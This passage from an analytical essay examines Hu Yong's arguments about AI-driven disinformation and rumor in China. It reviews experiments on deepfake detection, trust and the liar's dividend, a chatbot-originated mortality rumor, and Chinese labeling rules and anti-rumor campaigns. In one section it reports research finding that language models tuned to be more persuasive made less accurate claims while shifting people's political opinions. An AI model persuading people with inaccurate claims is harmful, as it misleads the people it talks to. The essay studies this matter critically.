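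Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. Working with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, they showed readers three pairs of pictures and asked whether AI had made the left one, the right one, both or neither. Readers answered correctly 28% of the time, while random guessing would give 25%. Only 207 of about 8,500 readers got all three right. However, the researchers wanted to show readers how hard the task is, so the score doesn't measure how well people spot the average fake they meet online.

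Rejecting genuine material matters more for Hu's argument than accepting fakes. In *How AI Deepfakes Are Breaking Our Ability to Trust What We See*, Hills describes recent research by Farid which found that people call real material fake as often as they call fake material real. Someone who is wrong 40% of the time either way and examines 100 videos, one of them fake, will wrongly reject about 40 genuine videos and have a 40% chance of accepting the fake. If fakes are as rare as the skeptics say, suspicious viewers will reject many more genuine videos than fakes. The calculation assumes that people inspect everything they watch, as they do in a test. In ordinary life, most people probably accept what they see without questioning it.

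The 2023 critique has held up least well on persuasion, though it was partly right. Simon, Altay and Mercier thought that political messages have small effects, with or without AI, because people are hard to persuade. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. The conversations changed people's opinions. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little, as the skeptics had expected. Special training and instructions to use plenty of facts and evidence added far more, but changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

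This is good evidence that AI can mislead people, but not that they lose faith in facts. The most persuasive models succeeded by offering what looked like information, which works only on people who still care about information. Hu argued in *「信息流行病」的傳播機理* that the purpose of an infodemic is not to convince anyone of one false thing, so his argument requires only that fakes leave people unsure, even if they persuade no one.

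### From uncertainty to distrust

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested almost exactly this claim in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a 4-second or 26-second clip with no explanation, and others saw the full video, in which the filmmaker Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. The researchers then asked whether Obama had really made the insult.

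About a sixth of the participants believed that he had, and a third were unsure. The unexplained clips left more people unsure than the full video did, a little over a third compared with a little over a quarter, but they did not deceive significantly more people. Those who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media.

This experiment fits Hu's argument more closely than any other because it links the fake to the loss of trust through uncertainty rather than deception. But the researchers randomly assigned the videos, not the uncertainty, and people who are easily left unsure may have trusted social media less to begin with. The experiment also measured trust only in news on social media. Someone who trusts a Facebook post less after seeing a deepfake may simply have learned something, and could still trust a court record or a newspaper.

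Campante and colleagues studied the effect on the newspaper. Between February 25 and March 9, 2025, they randomly assigned 17,199 people to one of two quizzes on the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s platform. One was the AI picture test. The other, which people found much easier, showed similar but genuine photographs and asked where they were taken. The researchers could also track visits to the newspaper's site and cancelled subscriptions for about 6,000 participants.

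The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in every outlet and platform measured, from public television to TikTok, and in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. This is the spillover that Hu's argument requires, because a quiz about AI pictures gave readers no evidence against any of these sources. But the effect on trust was very small, at around 0.05 standard deviations for a typical outlet and almost 0.1 for an index of all of them (the figure in the 2025 working paper). Trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 points, from an average of 2.91 out of 3.

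The same readers then used the newspaper more. Daily visits rose by 2.5% over the next three days, or roughly one extra visit per reader every nine days. That effect faded within a few weeks, but the effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 4% of the comparison group had cancelled, and the AI quiz had cut cancellations by nearly a third.

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Readers want accurate signals about the world, and every outlet's signal contains some noise. AI adds the same amount of noise to all of them, but a careful outlet can filter part of it out. For example, a good newspaper might have a noise level of 1 and a poor source a level of 3 before AI adds 2 to each. If the newspaper filters out three quarters of the addition, its level rises to 1.5, while the poor source's rises to 5. The newspaper has become less reliable, so readers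 are right to trust it a little less. They also have more reason to read it, because its advantage over the poor source has grown from 2 to 3.5.

This is the most serious evidence against Hu's conclusion, since it shows that distrust need not lead to a general loss of faith. Distrustful people could just as well return to institutions that check information. A survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust, so the small loss of trust may not last.

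Hu could still reasonably reply that the experiment only shows what people do when they have a reliable source to turn to. About 94% of the participants already subscribed to a respected newspaper, and the extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers hardly changed their habits. For people who already discount official news, like the Chinese audiences Hu described in 2011, a warning about fakes might only add to the doubt. The experiment also tested just one short quiz. Years of seeing fakes could have a larger effect, though nobody has yet shown that it does.

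The quiz contained fake pictures but no false news, so the drop in trust came from a lesson about AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier had warned that excessive alarm about AI could reduce trust in accurate news. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of AI literacy training, similarly suggests that people encounter misinformation less often than most assume but worry about it a good deal, and that the worry may itself damage trust in democratic institutions. If so, warnings like Hu's cause some of the erosion he describes.

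### Who gains from the doubt?

Hu's last step, from doubt to damage in public life, depends on someone using the doubt. One way to use it is to dismiss genuine evidence as fake, and the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the advantage gained this way the liar's dividend. Huxiu's commentary gives two examples from American courts. Tesla's lawyers argued that Elon Musk's recorded statements about self-driving cars might be deepfakes, and lawyers for people charged over the attack on the Capitol tried a similar argument. Liu Xuemin (2024), a Chinese law professor, warns that this "deepfake defense" could undermine the basis for trusting evidence in criminal trials. People can also use the tactic against an honest speaker. OnlySky's *AI ushers in the post-truth era of politics* reports that a Republican state legislator accused Zohran Mamdani, then running for mayor of New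 York, of using AI in a Spanish-language ad because his pronunciation was too good.

*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, measures the dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, then read a response that the researchers had invented. The politician falsely called the story fake news or a deepfake in some versions, and apologized or said nothing in others.

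Claiming that a real scandal was fake worked better than apologizing or staying silent, and it raised support even among people outside the politician's party. It worked against written reports but had little effect on people who had seen video of the scandal. It also did not reduce general trust in the media. So a politician can escape some of the blame for a real scandal, which is the loss of accountability Hu described in 2020, without the public giving up on facts in general.

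Simon, Altay and Mercier add that the tactic does not depend on AI. Trump questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2017, before convincing deepfakes were common. They think that whether such a denial succeeds depends largely on partisanship and existing trust in the speaker.

Hu's best reply is that the exception for video may no longer hold. Schiff and colleagues ran their experiments between 2020 and 2022, when most people had good reason to think that a clear video of a politician was real. The German readers who could barely beat chance in 2025 had much less reason to think that a photograph was real. If video is now as easy to dismiss as text was, a repeat of the experiments should find that crying fake works against both.

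## What remedies does Hu Yong propose, and do they fit his defense of rumor?

In the abstract of *AI-Driven Disinformation*, Hu rejects any purely psychological or purely technical fix and lists five approaches: sharing out accountability, having internet platforms act as gatekeepers, securing the normal supply of news, publishing enough good information to drown out the false, and raising the public's digital literacy. He gives no details there, so his other writing is the best guide to what he might mean.

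His 2011 list of remedies was shorter. When *Time Weekly* asked him how to clear up rumors on microblogs, he replied with an old saying, "the art lies outside the poetry" (China Media Project's translation), meaning that nobody could solve the problem by looking at microblogs alone. Two of his 2011 remedies, fair reporting and correction by users, return in the 2024 list as news supply and literacy. The 2024 list adds platforms and no longer includes government openness, which he had put first in 2011, as a separate item.

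### Which remedies continue the 2011 view?

Of Hu's remedies, securing the "normal" (正常) supply of news follows most directly from his theory that rumor fills gaps in what people know. But in his account of the Wenzhou crash, the normal supply was itself the problem. In American towns that have lost their newspapers, securing the supply mainly takes money. In China, officials would also have to let reporters publish unwelcome facts, and Hu's 2024 wording does not commit him to that.

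The proposal to drown falsehood in good information also fits Hu's defense of rumor, since it adds speech instead of removing it. It would do little against microtargeting, because a lie sent privately to one susceptible person never appears alongside the good information. Somebody also has to decide which information is good, and a government could bury an embarrassing report under approved stories and call it the same policy.

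Lu Jiayin, a journalism professor at Renmin University, offered one version of shared accountability in the *China Youth Daily* in October 2025. He compared an AI company to a carmaker, which must build a safe vehicle, and the user to a driver, who must obey the traffic rules. A Hangzhou court has reasoned similarly, according to *AI造谣正在“以假乱真”* (2026) ("AI rumors are passing for the real thing"), an explainer from an official rumor-refutation service. The court ordered the maker of an AI writing tool to pay 100,000 yuan because the tool produced "personal" recommendations for things its users had never tried. Shared accountability suits Hu's older view fairly well, because it moves some of the blame from the person who repeats a claim to the company that made it easy to invent, without anyone having to guess at the speaker's motives.

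Platform gatekeeping is much harder to reconcile with his defense of rumor. A gatekeeper has to judge posts before the facts are known, which is when Hu thought rumor was most useful. A platform that removes every unconfirmed claim about a train crash will remove real eyewitness accounts along with fake ones. In *「信息流行病」的傳播機理*, Hu also gave reason to distrust the gatekeepers, warning that dominant political and commercial bodies increasingly shape digital life and "feed" people particular news.

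Hu does not address this tension in the 2024 abstract or in his articles of 2025 and 2026. Platforms could ease it by policing conduct rather than claims. For example, they could act against an operator who poses as a thousand people without penalizing a resident who guesses wrongly about a crash.

In his 2026 essay on AI agents, Hu argues that identifying false content, labeling deepfakes and tracing individual attackers are no longer enough. Defenders also need to understand which networks are forming, how influence grows within them, and what perceptions someone is trying to design. They have to start early and work continuously on a large scale. Hu does not say who should do this. Few organizations besides platforms and governments have the data, and a system that can detect networks of bots can also detect real people organizing, such as a group of angry parents.

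### Literacy as resistance

Hu has developed literacy further than his other remedies. In *以批判的眼光重新学习 拒绝被算法塑形* ("Relearn with a critical eye, refuse to let algorithms shape you"), Hu (2025) divides data literacy into four kinds. Technical literacy covers reading data and using basic tools such as Python. Critical literacy means recognizing bias, algorithmic risk and hidden power. Ethical literacy concerns privacy, fairness and transparency. Practical literacy is the ability to use AI in daily life while still reflecting on it. He wants people to ask where data comes from, whose interests an algorithm serves and which voices the processing leaves out, and he calls the result a literacy of "resistance".

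This is very different from the usual advice on spotting fakes. The official explainer tells readers to check whether a speaker's lips match the sound, look for confirmation through official channels, pause when a post stirs strong emotion, look for an AI label and think before forwarding. Hu's article does not discuss fake news, but its lesson for someone watching a suspicious video would be to ask why a platform chose to show it to them.

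Hu also describes a limit that weakens his own remedy. Large technology companies and state institutions control most data, he writes, so even highly skilled citizens may have no institutional means of choosing or refusing. AI may worsen this by giving people results they cannot explain, a condition he calls "intelligent ignorance" (智能化的愚昧). He therefore wants citizens to join debates on data policy and challenge unfair algorithms. As in his 2010 remarks on netizens, this depends on people having enough rights. Without them, a literate public may recognize manipulation but be unable to do much about it.

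### Did one in 20 people born in the 1980s die?

In February 2025, posts across the Chinese internet claimed that 5.2% of people born in the 1980s had died by the end of 2024. Some added that this generation's death rate had overtaken that of people born in the 1970s. Most of the articles cited the 2020 national census, which could not have counted deaths in 2024. On February 19, the newspaper 现代快报 (2025) (*Modern Express*) carried an investigation by Shanghai's official rumor-refutation account.

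The investigators examined a popular graphic about the generation. Its total for births matched the 223 million people aged 30 to 39 whom the census counted in 2020, so it could not be the number born. They found no source for two other numbers, 212 million people and 11 million deaths. The 5.2% figure probably came from dividing 11 million by 212 million.

The census did record 193,517 deaths in this age group over one year, or fewer than one per thousand. This annual rate cannot by itself disprove a claim about all deaths since birth, so Li Ting, a professor at Renmin University, estimated survival in two ways, by following the same generation from one census to the next and by using the deaths that households reported. Both methods are flawed because early censuses missed some infants, the 2010 census counted many migrants twice, and households do not report every death. Even so, both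 showed that people born in the 1980s were surviving better than those born in the 1970s, with mortality far below 5.2%.

Li concluded that the claim had very probably begun in a conversation with an AI system. The system's answer included caveats that its data was limited and that the number was partly an estimate. People left out these caveats as they spread the number under alarming headlines, and WeChat's AI search feature then showed it to anyone who looked up the subject.

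The Shanghai account published its correction on February 18. Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025) reports that the state broadcaster blamed a probable "AI computation error", and that police detained three people as the source of the rumor and warned six others who had spread it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, later publicized the episode as a typical AI rumor. If Li is right about the origin, the rumor began as misinformation, and there is little evidence of deliberate deception.

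Hu does not ask in his articles on AI whether a rumor like this still reveals public anxiety, but his theory suggests an answer. He thought rumors expressed people's fears partly because people built them together. A chatbot can produce the 5.2% figure without anyone being afraid, so the way the rumor was made reveals little except how the software handles a hard question.

The public response is more informative, because many Chinese readers seem ready to believe that people like them are dying young. Bloggers called people born in the 1980s "the generation overdrawn by the times" (被时代透支的一代), and Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Oversight of AI-generated content urged amid misuse*, describe a public uproar. Annie Lab's *False* (2026) examined a similar claim that went viral the following February, that half of Chinese men die before 68. No official record supports it, and the 2020 census suggests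 a median age at death of around 73.

Even how widely a rumor spreads is an imperfect measure of anxiety. Some of the accounts wanted traffic, a search engine promoted the number, and bots can imitate worried people. Comments from identifiable people would be better evidence than a count of reposts. But bloggers who want traffic choose stories they expect readers to react to strongly, so their choices are also some evidence of what people worry about.

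The correction gives some support to Hu's faith in openness. Li could refute the claim because the census tables were public, and the detentions added nothing to her argument.

### China's labels and campaigns

China has turned some of the duties on Hu's list into binding rules:

| Date | Rules | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Issued November 2022 | Deepfake rules | Platforms label AI-made content, remove harmful material and set up ways to refute rumors |
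| Issued March 2025, in force since September 2025 | Labeling measures | AI-made text, sound, images and video carry visible labels and hidden metadata |
| In force since February 2026 | Livestream selling rules | Sellers who use AI-generated presenters keep telling viewers so |

The argument for labels is that detection is unreliable. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges and Responses of Generative Artificial Intelligence to the Governance of Online Information Content* that detection software flags some human writing as AI-made and misses much AI text that people have edited. Xin and Wang (2026) add in *Deepfake Risks Are Escalating, What Can Be Done?* that detectors have relied on visual flaws that are now disappearing. They want content labeled when it is made and the label checked when platforms distribute it.

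Labels suit Hu's older view because they inform readers without silencing anyone, but they would probably have done little against the mortality rumor. Headlines repeated the chatbot's number without its warnings, and they could just as easily have left out a label on the conversation. People who intend to deceive can also buy tools that remove watermarks, according to a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, *AI造谣“产业化”呼唤治理手段“系统化”* (2026) ("Industrialized AI rumors call for systematic governance").

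The campaigns against rumors are closer to what Hu criticized in 2011. In 2026 the internet regulator began a campaign against the misuse of AI, including poor labeling, fabricated news and mass-produced "digital slop" (数字泔水). The police have their own campaign, and on November 24 the Ministry of Public Security (2026) published ten cases from it, including a video of a glass bridge collapsing in Zhangjiajie, a story about a switched university entrance exam and footage of a factory making poisonous rice. The ministry attributed eight of the cases to a desire for attention and followers. Three people faced criminal measures and the rest received administrative penalties.

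Officials justify all this by saying that rumors cause public anxiety and disorder and, in the case of fake flood videos, interfere with relief work. Some of the harm is plain. For example, Shanghai police investigated an AI-written article that falsely promised a stem cell treatment for kidney disease to recruit patients. Hu's defense of rumor does not cover people who invent such claims for money.

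However, the powers reach well beyond them. Under the public security law, anyone who "deliberately" spreads rumors can be detained for up to ten days. The law now also allows fines of up to 1,000 yuan, twice the limit that Sixth Tone reported in 2025. Criminal penalties for false reports of disasters or epidemics go up to seven years. According to the official explainer, people who forward false information on a large scale are also responsible if they should have known it was false. That standard is broader than "deliberately" and hard to meet in the first hours of a flood.

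Xinhua's commentary calls for a national system to monitor rumors, a blacklist shared by platforms, and an internet-wide ban for accounts that break the rules on one site. It also says platforms should guard the "first gate" of information. Hu has proposed nothing so severe, but he has asked for gatekeepers and for early, continuous study of networks, and he has not explained how to keep either from turning into the kind of control Xinhua proposes.

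The main objection to such powers is that they also silence true reports. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading falsehoods after he warned former classmates about patients with SARS. The disease turned out to be Covid-19, but he was right about the danger, so his message was the kind of rumor Hu had defended.

### Do official rebuttals persuade anyone?

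A rebuttal seems milder than a detention, and a government that publishes evidence is doing something like what Hu recommended in 2011. Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Wedging and Chilling*, studied one such rebuttal on Weibo, a Chinese microblog. In March 2019, users were protesting about food safety at a Chengdu school. On the morning of March 17, a provincial newspaper's account announced that official investigators had found the claims false. The researchers compared posts before and after 11:00, when other accounts began to repeat the news. If nothing else changed at that moment, a sudden jump or drop in the posts should reflect the rebuttal.

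They analyzed 26,948 posts and comments, using software to classify each writer's political attitude and view of the facts. They also scored each post from 0 to 4, giving one point each for reposting, mentioning another account, adding a hashtag and calling for attention. At the cutoff this score fell by 0.062, which they describe as almost 50%, though it is about a third of the average for the whole period. People's views of the facts and their political attitudes did not change significantly.

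Zhang and Gao offer two explanations. Moderate users may accept the rebuttal while critics reject it, dividing the two groups. Critics may also read the rebuttal as a sign of what the government will tolerate, assume that everyone else has accepted it, and go quiet. They call this a subtle form of digital repression.

The fall in sharing is better established than the reasons for it. The estimated fall was statistically significant among dissidents (0.052) but not among other users, whose estimate was larger (0.094) but came from about a third as many posts. The study therefore does not show that dissidents reacted more strongly. The later comments also appeared under posts that carried the rebuttal, where people may have had less reason to add a hashtag or call for attention. Censors may have deleted some posts, and the researchers could not follow individuals over time.

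The result roughly fits Hu's account of 2011, in which Chinese audiences had learned to discount official news. It also means officials who see sharing collapse may wrongly believe they have convinced people. Less sharing is still a benefit when a claim is false. But neither of Zhang and Gao's explanations depends on the claim being false, so a rebuttal could reduce sharing of an accurate report in the same way. Zhang and Gao cite Wang and Huang's earlier finding that when the truth then comes out, people trust the government's rebuttals less and become less satisfied with the government.
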